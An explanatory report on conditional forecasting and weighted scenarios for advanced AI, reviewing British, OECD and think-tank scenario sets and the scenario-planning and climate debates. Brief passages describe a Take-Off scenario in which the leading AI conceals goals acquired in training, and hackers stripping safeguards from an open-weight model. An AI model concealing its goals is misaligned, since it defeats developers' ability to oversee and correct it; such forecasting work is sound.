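# Conditional forecasts and weighted scenarios for advanced AI

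## What are scenarios, forecasts and conditional forecasts?

Weighted scenarios and conditional forecasts are methods for reasoning about a future that could unfold in too many ways for one prediction to cover. Researchers divide the future into a few broad possibilities, estimate how likely each one is, and then estimate what would happen within each. The methods grew out of military strategy, corporate planning and statistics in the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers now apply them to advanced AI, meaning systems that could match or exceed people at most kinds of work. Nearly every question about such systems depends on another open question. For example, the chance that AI puts millions of people out of work depends on how fast the technology improves.

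### The basic terms

A *forecast* is a statement of how likely an outcome is, or of the most likely value of some quantity, usually by a given date. "There is a 30% chance of rain in Oslo tomorrow" is a forecast. A single forecast like this is almost impossible to refute, because rain and sunshine are both compatible with 30%, but a few hundred can be tested together. If it rains on about 30% of the days to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance, the forecaster is well calibrated. Forecasters also need what researchers call resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to different cases, which Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004) discuss alongside calibration in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

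A *scenario* is a description of one way the future could go, which people use to reason about consequences. Its author need not expect it to happen. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, quote an early definition, from 1967, of a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events leading to a possible future". *The Scenario Culture* (2019), a paper on scenarios in climate, energy and insurance law, distinguishes forecasters, who extrapolate from the past, from scenario authors, who adopt plausible assumptions and work out what follows. In practice the two overlap, because forecasters also make assumptions and scenario authors mostly choose assumptions they think are likely enough to matter.

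The word "scenario" also has two different meanings, and most problems with assigning probabilities to scenarios come from confusing them. A *narrative scenario* is a single detailed story about a sequence of particular events, such as *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes *AI 2027* as tracing a specific trajectory from existing systems to AI that automates AI research. The probability that such a story comes true exactly as written is close to zero, because each added detail is another way for it to be false. A *scenario class* is a category of futures, such as "rapid AI progress by 2030", that is broad enough to be given a meaningful probability.

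*The Scenario Culture* gives an example from energy planning. A planner typically writes down an electricity price for every year of the scenario. The real price will almost certainly not follow that path exactly, so giving the path a probability is arguably meaningless. The planner could instead describe the price only as high, medium or low and give each category a probability, but would later need a specific number to put into a computer model.

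The probability a forecaster assigns to a scenario class is its *scenario weight*. If the classes are exclusive (no future belongs to two of them) and exhaustive (every future belongs to one), the weights sum to one.

A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of an outcome on the assumption that a stated condition holds. The notation is P(outcome | condition), where the bar means "given", and the definition is

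P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

The probability of A given B is the share of the probability on futures in which B happens that lies on futures in which A happens too. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of some harm if AI progress is rapid hasn't said how likely rapid progress is. The forecaster also hasn't said what would happen if somebody deliberately sped progress up, which is a harder, causal question.

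An *unconditional forecast* takes every possibility into account, weighted by its probability. The name is slightly misleading, because every forecast depends on what the forecaster knows. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named the field of decision analysis, made this dependence explicit in his notation. According to *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute from the operations-research society INFORMS, he followed the physicist Edwin Jaynes in writing every probability as conditional on a person's state of information, which Howard marked with an ampersand. In this notation, P(A) is short for P(A | &). Two people with different information can give different unconditional forecasts without either having made a mistake.

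### A worked example

The *law of total probability* connects the two kinds of forecast. The unconditional chance of an outcome equals the sum, over all the classes, of each class's weight times the chance of the outcome within that class. With H for the outcome and S₁, S₂ and so on for the classes:

P(H) = P(S₁) × P(H | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(H | S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(H | Sₙ)

This holds because every future in which H happens belongs to exactly one class, so the probability of H is the sum of the probabilities of "H and S₁", "H and S₂" and so on. By the definition of conditional probability, each of these equals the weight of the class times the probability of H given that class.

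The numbers in the following example are invented. A forecaster divides possible futures into three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid AI progress) and asks how likely some serious harm is.

| Class of AI progress | Weight | Chance of the harm in that class | Weight × chance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 2% | 0.80% | 13% |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 2.25% | 37% |
| Rapid | 15% | 20% | 3.00% | 50% |
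| All classes | 100% | | 6.05% | 100% |

The unconditional chance of the harm is 6.05%. The least likely class accounts for about half of it. Moderate progress, the most likely future, accounts for a little over a third, so a planner who prepares only for that future misses most of the risk.

The last column comes from *Bayes' rule*, which reverses a conditional probability. The probability of a class given the outcome equals the class's weight times the chance of the outcome in that class, divided by the unconditional chance of the outcome:

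P(Sᵢ | H) = P(Sᵢ) × P(H | Sᵢ) / P(H)

For the rapid class this is 0.15 × 0.20 / 0.0605, or 49.6%. A forecaster who learned only that the harm had occurred should raise the probability of being in a rapid world from 15% to about 50%. People often confuse the 49.6% with the 20% in the table, which is the chance of harm given rapid progress. The same rule works for any other evidence. *The Scenario Culture* accordingly treats a scenario's probability as a prior, a starting value that later data can revise.

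The table also shows which disagreements between forecasters affect the total. Each percentage point of weight that moves from slow to rapid adds 0.18 points, because the two classes differ by 18 points in their chance of harm. If all three classes had the same chance of harm, disagreements about the speed of AI progress would change the weights but not the estimate of this risk.

Forecasts are often about a quantity with many possible values, such as the year in which AI reaches some milestone. Each class then has its own probability distribution over years, and the weighted average of these distributions is called a *mixture distribution*. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability in class i that the milestone comes by year t, and wᵢ is the weight of class i, the mixture is F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t). A mixture can have more than one peak, so its mean can be a year in which the milestone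 is unlikely. For example, if two hypothetical classes have equal weight, and the milestone comes within a year or two of 2030 in one and within a year or two of 2060 in the other, the mean is about 2045.

*The Scenario Culture* similarly suggests that it may be inappropriate to model the real world as an average of several worlds, because at most one of several exclusive scenarios will occur. That is a fair objection to reading 2045 as a description of what will happen, but a weaker one to the mixture itself, which represents the forecaster's uncertainty. Likewise, none of the three worlds in the table has a 6.05% chance of harm. The forecaster arrives at that figure only because they cannot tell which world will occur.

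### When classes overlap or leave futures out

The law of total probability holds only for classes that are exclusive and exhaustive, and real lists of scenarios frequently are neither.

Suppose the forecaster adds a fourth class to the table, "an AI arms race between states", with a weight of 30% and a 10% chance of the harm. An arms race can accompany slow, moderate or rapid progress, so the new class overlaps the old ones. The weights now sum to 130% and the formula gives 9.05%. Dividing every weight by 1.3 makes them sum to 100% again and gives about 7.0%, which is still wrong because every arms-race future counts twice. The correct figure remains 6.05%, since the first three classes already covered everything. To include the arms race correctly, the forecaster has to split each of the original three classes into a version with an arms race and a version without, and then supply six weights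 and six chances of harm. Morphological analysis, which lists combinations of factors and removes the incompatible ones, is a systematic way to do this.

Omitting a scenario does more damage, partly because the weights can still add up to 100%. If the forecaster drops rapid progress as too unlikely to include and rescales the other two weights, the estimate falls to 3.6%.

Leaving possible futures out of the scenarios is an even worse problem. Suppose that "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" all assume that AI keeps improving, and that there is a 10% chance that it does not or that something else happens outside all three. The 6.05% is then a conditional forecast that the forecaster has mistaken for an unconditional one. The true unconditional chance is 0.9 × 6.05% plus 0.1 times the chance of harm in the missing class. Nobody has estimated that chance of harm, so the total could be anywhere from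 5.4% to 15.4%. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis largely assumes current investment and improvement will persist. They name another "AI winter", a long stall in research, as a plausible alternative but do not work it out in detail.

*The Scenario Culture* calls probabilities ill-defined when the scenarios do not cover all the possibilities, and suggests adding a "something else" scenario with its own probability. This makes the weights well-defined but helps less with the conditional forecasts, because it is hard to say how dangerous a future is when it is described only as unlike the other scenarios.

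*Deep uncertainty* means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model that connects causes to outcomes, or on the list of possible outcomes. The arithmetic above still holds, but the parties have no agreed numbers to put into it, and some scenario planners conclude that they should not assign probabilities at all.

### Scenario writing and decision analysis

Scenarios and probabilities entered planning separately. Historians usually trace scenario writing to Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND during the early Cold War, who tried to think through nuclear war in concrete steps when most people avoided the subject. Spaniol and Rowland recount that he gave two- or three-day lectures, with charts of casualties under different wartime conditions, and turned them into *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. The 1967 definition of a scenario comes from his later book with Wiener, *The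 Year 2000*. By the late 1950s, a French school around the philosopher and civil servant Gaston Berger had established its own practice of planning for several futures.

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made the method famous in business. Pierre Wack, who ran the department responsible, describes how this happened in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). In 1965 Shell introduced a system for planning six years ahead, which was based, without anyone quite intending it, on the assumption that current trends would continue. Studies that looked further ahead then suggested that the oil market would switch from a buyers' to a sellers' market. Wack, an economist at Shell's French company who knew Kahn's work, tried out scenarios there on two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the French government's oil policy. Shell began experimenting with scenarios in place of forecasts in 1971 and recommended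 them throughout the group in 1973.

Wack accepted forecasts in quiet times but complained that they fail when they matter most. He gave the example of five prominent forecasters whose median prediction in 1981 was that American output would grow by 2.1% in 1982. It fell by 1.8%. He was nearly as critical of his own first scenarios, which combined obvious uncertainties and gave managers nothing to act on. He found it more useful to look for what was the same in every scenario. In all of Shell's 1971 scenarios, for instance, Iran's oil reserves would shrink relative to its production, so Shell could conclude without weighting the scenarios that Iran would sooner or later want higher prices more than higher output.

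The *Harvard Business Review* claimed in its introduction to Wack's article that scenarios had prepared Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. Wack led the scenario work himself, and his account describes one company's success. Spaniol and Rowland think managers elsewhere may have lost interest in scenarios when they failed to repeat Shell's success.

Smith and von Winterfeldt trace decision analysis back to Thomas Bayes, whose procedure for revising probabilities was published in 1763, and to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who showed between the world wars that a person's probabilities can be inferred from the gambles they prefer. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage combined this idea of personal probability with a theory of how people should value outcomes. Howard Raiffa at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford turned these ideas into a practical discipline.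 INFORMS relates that a participant in a seminar at General Electric asked Ronald Howard whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. He said it could, then spent the night wondering how. The term "decision analysis" first appeared in print in his 1966 paper, and Raiffa's textbook *Decision Analysis* followed in 1968.

The main idea that scenario writers inherit from Howard is that a probability measures somebody's state of knowledge. A forecaster can therefore give a probability to an event that has never happened and can happen only once, and others can check the forecaster's probabilities against the rules of arithmetic. On the older view, a probability is a long-run frequency, so such an event has no probability to estimate.

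Forecasts of advanced AI draw on both traditions, using scenarios to describe worlds that nobody has seen and decision analysis to weigh them. Advanced AI has few precedents, and Sarma and colleagues point out that human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet judge forecasters by how accurately they predicted it. Past predictions were mostly informal and had vague targets. The report cites an analysis of 95 of them in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier forecasts that had failed. Definitions are also contested. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Outcomes also depend on choices that governments and companies have not yet made, so the RAND report (drafted mostly by language models under human direction)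 recommends asking how a forecast would change under different policies.

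## How is a set of AI scenarios built?

Most teams build AI scenarios in roughly the same way. They list the factors that could shape the future, decide which values each factor might take, and combine the values into possible worlds. This soon produces more worlds than anyone could describe, so the teams discard most of them, and much of the judgement lies in choosing which ones. A forecaster weighting the remaining scenarios needs to know which worlds the team discarded and why.

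### Morphological analysis

The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s and used it to list possible designs for jet engines. The analyst draws up a table in which each column lists the possible values of one factor. A combination consists of one value from every column. The analyst then compares the values two at a time, crosses out pairs that could not plausibly occur together, and removes every combination that contains such a pair.

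The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used this method for its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The team consulted more than 70 experts and did most of the work in 2023, in a hurry, to have material ready for that November's AI Safety Summit. It identified 27 uncertainties through workshops and desk research, then grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*, factors it judged both important and highly uncertain. These were how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

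The team gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, the lower extreme was gradual improvement in systems that respond to requests under human oversight. The higher extreme was an early form of artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at or above human level on most cognitive tasks) that could improve itself and set its own goals. GO-Science called this two-outcome approach an unrealistic simplification, but needed it to limit the number of combinations.

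Five factors with two values each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and eliminated combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent. Ruling out low capability together with high use, for instance, would have removed eight of the 32, because the other three factors can combine in 2³ ways. The eliminations left 13 combinations, which experts voted on. The team used the votes to choose five that were diverse and interesting enough to develop into full narratives.

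No step in this procedure measured likelihood. The consistency check tested whether a future could happen, and the vote selected which futures to describe. The eight combinations that lost the vote had already passed the consistency check. The team also deliberately left out largely favourable futures. It wanted officials to test policies against the scenarios, so it assumed no new action by the British government, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would require such action. The gloominess of the 2023 set is therefore a design choice, not an estimate of how probable bad outcomes are.

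Comparing values in pairs saves work only on problems larger than this one. The five two-valued factors here have 32 full combinations and 40 pairs of values, while six factors on five-point scales have 15,625 combinations and only 375 pairs.

### The British scenarios of 2026

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) uses six factors, each on a five-point scale. After comments from reviewers, the team separated job losses from adoption, so that a scenario could have widespread use of AI without mass unemployment. It also rewrote all five narratives, though four have a recognisable predecessor in the earlier set.

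The scores in the table come from the narratives' headings. A high score for distribution means that many developers compete and access is easy, and a high score for displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers. One score differs in an annex to the report, which gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution.

| Scenario | AI progress | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
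|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In Slow Burn, firms give AI little autonomy, job losses stay mostly in junior roles, and defences against misuse generally keep up. In Open Frontier, AI is about as capable, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best proprietary ones. Businesses benefit from cheap AI, but hackers use it too, and their attacks outpace the defences.

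If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. Augmented Growth describes an economic boom in which people still supervise most work, overall unemployment stays stable, and allied countries share safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate and firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs.

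In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029, after automating much of its own development. The United States and China are in an arms race, and the leading system conceals goals it acquired accidentally in training.

Grouping the scenarios this way lets a reader compare those with similar AI capability and see what else matters. Job displacement rises from 1 to 3 between the two slow scenarios and from 2 to 4 between the two middle ones, so in the team's judgement the technology alone doesn't determine what happens to jobs.

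Take-Off has no such counterpart. The highest capability score appears only alongside the lowest scores for security and cooperation, so a reader can't tell how much of the danger comes from rapid progress, how much from hidden goals and how much from the arms race. In the earlier edition, "AI on a Knife Edge" scored 4 for safety and "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scored 1. Because the two overlapped, GO-Science merged them and gave the result a 1, which it also considered a better fit for the themes of "AI on a Knife Edge". As a result, the set no longer includes a scenario with very rapid progress and reasonably secure systems.

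The set also has no scenario that combines high capability with low adoption. GO-Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume better AI will lead to more use, although laws, costs or organisational habits could prevent this. None of the scenarios shows a complete stall in AI progress either. The scale runs between plausible outcomes for 2030, and a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

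The team also says that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that the future could move from one to another. The law of total probability therefore can't apply to the five stories as they stand. The three trajectories are better suited to weighting, but someone would first have to define where "a minority" of tasks ends and "most" begins, and add a category for a stall.

### Sorting futures by one dimension

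Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, avoided having too many combinations by sorting futures only by the pace of AI progress. In their four classes, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They wrote the paper for the OECD and drew on expert interviews and on trends in what AI systems can do.

To make the classes concrete, they used the length of task that an AI system can complete at least half the time, measured by how long it would take a human expert. They also scored nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level.

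| Class | Assumption about the trend | Software task in mid-2030 | Problem-solving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Task length doubles from its 2025 level, then stops growing | 4 hours | 2 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days | 3 |
| Progress continues | Doublings come at the current rate | 24 days | 4 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before | More than a month | 5 |

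Numbers like these make it easier to say later which class came true, but they go out of date quickly. The paper used information up to October 2025. By February 2026, when it was published, the best systems could complete software tasks about 12 hours long, according to measurements by the research organisation METR that GO-Science cites. That is three times the length the stall scenario gives for 2030. AI progress could still stall, but at a higher level, at least in software. Anyone assigning a weight to this class has to decide whether it means "no further progress from now" or "about 4 hours in 2030", because the second is almost certainly already false.

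The classes also have gaps between them. A system that could handle ten-day software tasks in 2030 would fall between slow and continued progress. Hobbs and colleagues say their scenarios leave out some plausible futures, such as one in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. A forecaster could close these gaps fairly easily by choosing cut-offs for task length, such as one day, ten days and one month, and classifying each future by the level it reaches in 2030. Every future, including the one that plateaus after 2027, would then belong to exactly one class.

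A single dimension hides differences between abilities, however. The four main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates, so the paper adds two variants to each class that relax this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues overall but memory lags behind, which also limits social interaction and problem solving. Even with the variants, the classes describe only what AI can do, not who controls it or whether it is safe. The British pairs suggest that these factors can make the difference between a boom and a recession at the same level of capability.

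### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, kept more dimensions than the British team and defined them more precisely. It started with 25 factors that could change important policy decisions and narrowed them to nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible. It dropped public backlash because backlash acts mainly through other factors, and job loss because it mostly results from them.

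Each of the nine became a yes-or-no question. Can AI speed up the whole AI research and development process at least threefold? Is one developer at least a year ahead of its competitors? Have at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed on binding limits to AI development? These thresholds are partly arbitrary, but they let people who disagree about the future agree on what would settle each question.

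Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team went through pairs and triplets of answers and discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It describes four exclusions, three of pairs and one of a triplet, which alone leave 210 combinations. It then grouped the combinations it kept into about ten typical worlds.

A scenario missing from the set is not necessarily unlikely. For example, the team left out futures in which powerful *open-weight* models (models that anyone can download and modify) exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because misuse matters more to policymakers and it wanted to keep the set small, "not because it is unlikely".

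Excluding futures that have powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse is reasonable for a planning exercise but would badly distort a forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that powerful open-weight models have a 60% chance of existing, and that if they do, there is a 70% chance of no large-scale misuse. The excluded futures then have a total probability of 42%. Large-scale misuse occurs in every remaining future that has these models, although the forecaster gave it a 30% chance if they exist.

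Teams also disagree about which futures are plausible. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an AI arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would probably not give AI such priority. Britain's Open Frontier describes a similar future, in which AI progress is slow and the world is split into American and Chinese spheres, with export controls and conflict in East Asia. The definitions differ, since the Centre's arms race requires both governments to launch projects worth more than $10 billion.

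*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) turns the Centre's work into five narratives, placed roughly on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. In "The Plateau", developers run short of high-quality data and investors lose interest. In "Big AI", a few American companies dominate. The set also covers geopolitical competition and a rapid take-off driven by self-improving AI.

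The narratives have alternative endings, which makes them harder to weight. In one ending of "The Plateau", a company's last enormous training run brings only modest gains, and AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool. In the other, the run succeeds, AI progress resumes, a rival releases a comparable open-weight model, and hackers remove its safeguards. A forecaster who gave "The Plateau" 30% would have to say whether the 30% covered both endings.

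### Rating the ingredients

Researchers can also ask outside experts about individual conditions before combining them into scenarios. In a 2023 survey by Kyle Kilian and co-authors, specialists in the public and private sectors rated possible conditions of future AI for likelihood and impact. The respondents were more confident about a world of many interacting AI agents than about a single powerful one. They were also concerned about AI that fails to follow its developers' intentions or seeks influence.

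Such ratings help a team decide which conditions deserve attention, but they are not probabilities. A rating of 4 out of 5 need not mean twice the chance of a 2, and two experts who both choose 4 may have quite different probabilities in mind. Ratings of mutually exclusive conditions also need not add up to any particular total.

The ratings are also hard to combine. Suppose five conditions each receive a 4, and every expert uses 4 to mean a 70% chance. The average rating for a scenario with all five is still 4, but if the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is only about 17%. If they are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 0% to 70%, and rating each condition separately can't narrow the range.

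### Cross-impact analysis

To narrow the set of possible combinations, experts have to judge how the conditions depend on each other. In *cross-impact analysis*, which the futurists Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in 1966, experts estimate the chance of each event in a list, and then how that chance would change if each of the other events occurred. A computer can use these estimates to simulate thousands of futures. In each run it takes the events in random order, decides by a weighted draw whether each one happens, and adjusts the chances of those still undecided. The combinations that come up most often are candidates for scenarios.

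Morphological analysis sorts pairs into possible and impossible, while cross-impact analysis gives each pair a number. Those numbers have to obey the rules of probability, and people's first guesses often don't. Let A be a binding international agreement on AI by 2030, and B a serious AI accident before then. An expert might say:

- P(A) = 30%
- P(B) = 50%
- P(A | B) = 70%

The three numbers are inconsistent, though each sounds sensible, since a bad accident might well push governments to act. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B) = 0.70 × 0.50 = 35%. But an accident and an agreement together can't be more likely than an agreement alone, which the expert put at 30%. With the other two numbers fixed, P(A | B) can be at most 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%, and at 60% there could never be an agreement without an accident.

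The expert therefore has to change something. They might lower P(A | B) to 50%, which makes the chance of both events 25% and leaves 5% for an agreement without an accident. The chance of an agreement if there is no accident is then 0.05 / 0.50 = 10%. It is easy to forget that this last number has to fall below the overall 30% if an accident would make an agreement more likely. For example, an expert's estimates are also incoherent if they think that an accident would raise the chance of an agreement from 30% to 50%, but that the chance would stay at 30% without one, because the overall chance would then be 40%.

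Checking every pair isn't enough either. Suppose three events each have a 50% chance, and if any one of them happens, each of the others has only a 20% chance. The probabilities for any two of the events are consistent, and give a 10% chance that both happen. But with all three, the chance that at least one happens would have to be at least 120% (150% minus 3 × 10%), which is impossible. A morphological analyst who compares only pairs can also miss conflicts of this kind, which is a good reason to compare triplets, as the Centre does.

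The main drawback of the method is the number of judgements it requires. Six events need six starting probabilities and 30 conditional ones, and ten events need ten and 90. GO-Science describes how events affect each other in words instead. For example, it explains that higher capability tends to reduce security because safety measures lag behind, and to reduce cooperation by encouraging an arms race, though it might also prompt countries to cooperate. This takes much less effort and is probably easier for policymakers to use, but it can't reveal an inconsistency like the 35%.

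Assigning probabilities also keeps rare combinations in the forecast. Crossing out a pair as implausible has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and small probabilities add up when a team crosses out many combinations. The British team removed 19 of its 32 combinations in 2023 before the experts voted. If each of those had only a 1% chance, the team would have excluded outcomes with a combined probability of 19%.

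## Should scenarios be given probabilities?

The British and OECD teams described their scenarios without saying how likely each was. Many scenario planners consider this good practice. Critics reply that nobody can decide how much to spend on a danger without some idea of its probability. Planners have argued about this since the 1970s, and climate scientists had much the same dispute over emissions scenarios in the early 2000s.

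### The dispute among scenario planners

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes how two of the first corporate scenario projects took opposite approaches. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric wrote four scenarios for the American consumer market and gave each an intuitive probability. Pierre Wack's team at Shell wrote two scenarios for the oil market without probabilities. Wack wanted managers to rely less on statistical forecasts, and a scenario with a probability looked too much like one. Wilson later joined the consulting group at SRI International and stopped using probabilities too. Former Shell and SRI planners then persuaded most of the next generation of scenario planners to leave probabilities out.

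Millett, by contrast, worked with probabilities. At Battelle, an American research institute, he managed the redevelopment of software that builds scenarios by cross-impact analysis. The software could handle up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes.

Planners who object to probabilities worry mainly about how managers will use them. A manager who hears that one scenario has a 60% chance may prepare for that one and forget the others, although an unlikely scenario can be the most dangerous or most profitable. Millett reports that the usual advice is to consider all the scenarios equally likely and plan for each.

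Taken literally, this advice assigns probabilities. Five equally likely scenarios that cover every possibility have a 20% chance each, and a 20% chance of catastrophe would justify far more spending than a 1% chance. The planners may only mean that every scenario deserves attention, which is sensible, but they can say that and still state how likely each one is. A manager who multiplies the chance of each scenario by the damage it would cause has no reason to ignore the unlikely ones. In the invented example at the start of this report, rapid AI progress had a weight of only 15% but accounted for half of the total risk.

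Leaving out probabilities doesn't make people treat scenarios equally. In Millett's experience, teams and executives favour the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to suit the company's culture and hopes. He argues that probabilities force them to consider a likely future they dislike. He bases this on more than 100 of his own projects, most of which used probabilities, and doesn't compare them with similar projects that didn't.

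Another objection is that nobody knows enough to assign the probabilities, yet "30%" looks like a measurement even if somebody guessed it in a workshop. Opponents add that teams can usually agree on a set of plausible scenarios but rarely on their probabilities, so asking for numbers divides the team. But the members presumably disagreed already, and Millett thinks it is useful to expose the disagreement, because people who have to defend a number explain assumptions they would otherwise leave unspoken.

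Forecasters can also express their uncertainty by giving a range of probabilities. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example can say only that rapid progress has a 5% to 30% chance, and divides the rest between slow and moderate progress in the same proportions as before. If the chances of harm in each class stay the same, the overall chance of harm is between 4.4% and 8.5%. This range is wide, but it rules out both 1% and 20%, which a list of plausible scenarios does not.

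Opponents can also object that a detailed story has almost no chance of coming true. That is a good reason not to put a probability on a narrative scenario, but it doesn't apply to scenario classes.

The main argument for giving scenarios probabilities is that people can't compare risks without them. In *Probabilistic scenario analysis*, the climate researchers van Vuuren and Riahi give the example of an asteroid that could destroy the Earth. This information is hard to act on without knowing that the chance is one in a billion, because the asteroid would come first in any list of priorities ordered by severity alone.

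Millett recommends giving scenarios probabilities if there is enough time and money, if the team understands probabilities, and if the organisation and its managers are comfortable with numbers. These are good tests of whether an organisation will use probabilities well, but they don't settle whether anyone can give a meaningful probability to a future that depends on political decisions, which was the main question in the climate dispute.

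### The climate scenarios of 2000

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of twenty-first-century greenhouse-gas emissions in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. Six modelling teams produced them, and they belonged to four families, each based on a different story about population, economic growth and technology. The IPCC assigned no probabilities to the scenarios and described all 40 as "equally valid".

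To keep readers from working out probabilities for themselves, the IPCC summary stated that no scenario was a central or best guess, and that the number of scenarios with a particular result did not show how likely that result was. Modellers may publish many similar scenarios because the assumptions are convenient or because a client asked for them. The 40 scenarios left out the "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios in the literature, so even correct weights would have missed some possible futures.

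The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected the following year in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Policymakers had to decide how much to spend on preventing a dangerous amount of warming, and they could not tell from a range of scenarios whether that amount was likely or unlikely. Supporters of probabilities also warned that if experts declined to estimate them, politicians would make their own estimates to suit their politics.

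Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations. Emissions over the twenty-first century cannot be observed repeatedly, and they depend on human decisions that may follow different rules from past ones. In van Vuuren and Riahi's summary of the dispute, opponents call subjective probabilities in such a situation "a dismissal of uncertainty in favor of spuriously constructed expert opinion".

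This reply assumes that probabilities must be frequencies, which Howard and other decision analysts deny. But even if the events of a single century can have probabilities, experts who know very little about how societies will behave in 2080 can still give precise but worthless numbers. Policymakers may trust those numbers because they came from experts.

Schneider's side was right that users would supply their own weights. In July 2001, two climate modellers who were estimating probabilities for future warming needed a probability for each emissions path. The IPCC had given none, so they assumed that 35 of its scenarios were equally likely.

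Even equal weights depend on how the futures are grouped. The IPCC divided one of its four scenario families, A1, into three groups by energy technology, making six groups in all. Weighting the four families equally, and then dividing A1's share equally, gives the fossil-fuel-intensive group a probability of 1/4 × 1/3, or about 8%. Weighting the six groups equally gives it 1/6, or about 17%, which is twice as high without any new information.

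### Testing policies before estimating probabilities

Nakicenovic later helped to write a proposal that avoided much of this dispute, *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004). The paper accepted that probabilities work well for clearly defined problems. For example, researchers can estimate how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases by comparing models with temperature records since 1856. It described the same methods as much less convincing for population, technology and politics, which affect one another and may change in ways that researchers can't infer from the past century.

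The usual procedure, which they called "predict-then-act", starts with agreed probabilities and then ranks the policies. They proposed starting with the policies instead. Analysts would test each policy in many possible futures, find the ones in which it failed, and only then ask how likely those futures were.

Both procedures can use the same computer runs. Suppose a model simulates thousands of futures with randomly chosen assumptions. In the usual procedure, the analyst weights the assumptions and reports a probability distribution for the temperature in 2100. In the alternative, the analyst separates the runs where a policy did well from those where it did badly, and looks for what the bad runs have in common. Decision-makers can then look for a cheap way to protect themselves against those futures.

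Working out the probability at which a decision would change often reduces the number of probabilities that people have to agree on. Suppose a sea wall costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if the sea rises quickly, but none if it doesn't. On average, the wall is worth building if the chance of a rapid rise is above 10%. Two officials who put that chance at 20% and 60% can both support the wall without resolving their disagreement. If they put it at 5% and 15%, their disagreement affects the decision, but they know which probability they need to discuss.

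Lempert and colleagues describe an earlier study of emissions policy in which the choice of near-term strategy depended mainly on the chance of severe climate damage and the chance of large swings in the climate. The analysts could therefore show how high these two probabilities would have to be before another strategy became better.

The proposal still relies on subjective judgement, as its proponents admit. Analysts choose the models, the range of assumptions and the list of policies, and a policy can look safe because nobody tested it in a future where it would fail. The proponents call their approach more subjective in many respects, because decision-makers have to choose openly which dangers to remain exposed to. They think the older procedure is probably more useful where the science can define a problem tightly.

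### Worst cases and expected cases

Later climate scenarios also appeared without probabilities, and one of them, RCP8.5, caused a new dispute. It is a pathway with very high emissions, named for the 8.5 watts of additional heating per square metre of the Earth's surface that it reaches by 2100. Van Vuuren and Riahi describe a world of 12 billion people that turns towards coal, and place the pathway at the high end of more than 500 published scenarios. Many studies nevertheless called it "business as usual", which readers naturally took to mean the future to expect if governments did nothing more.

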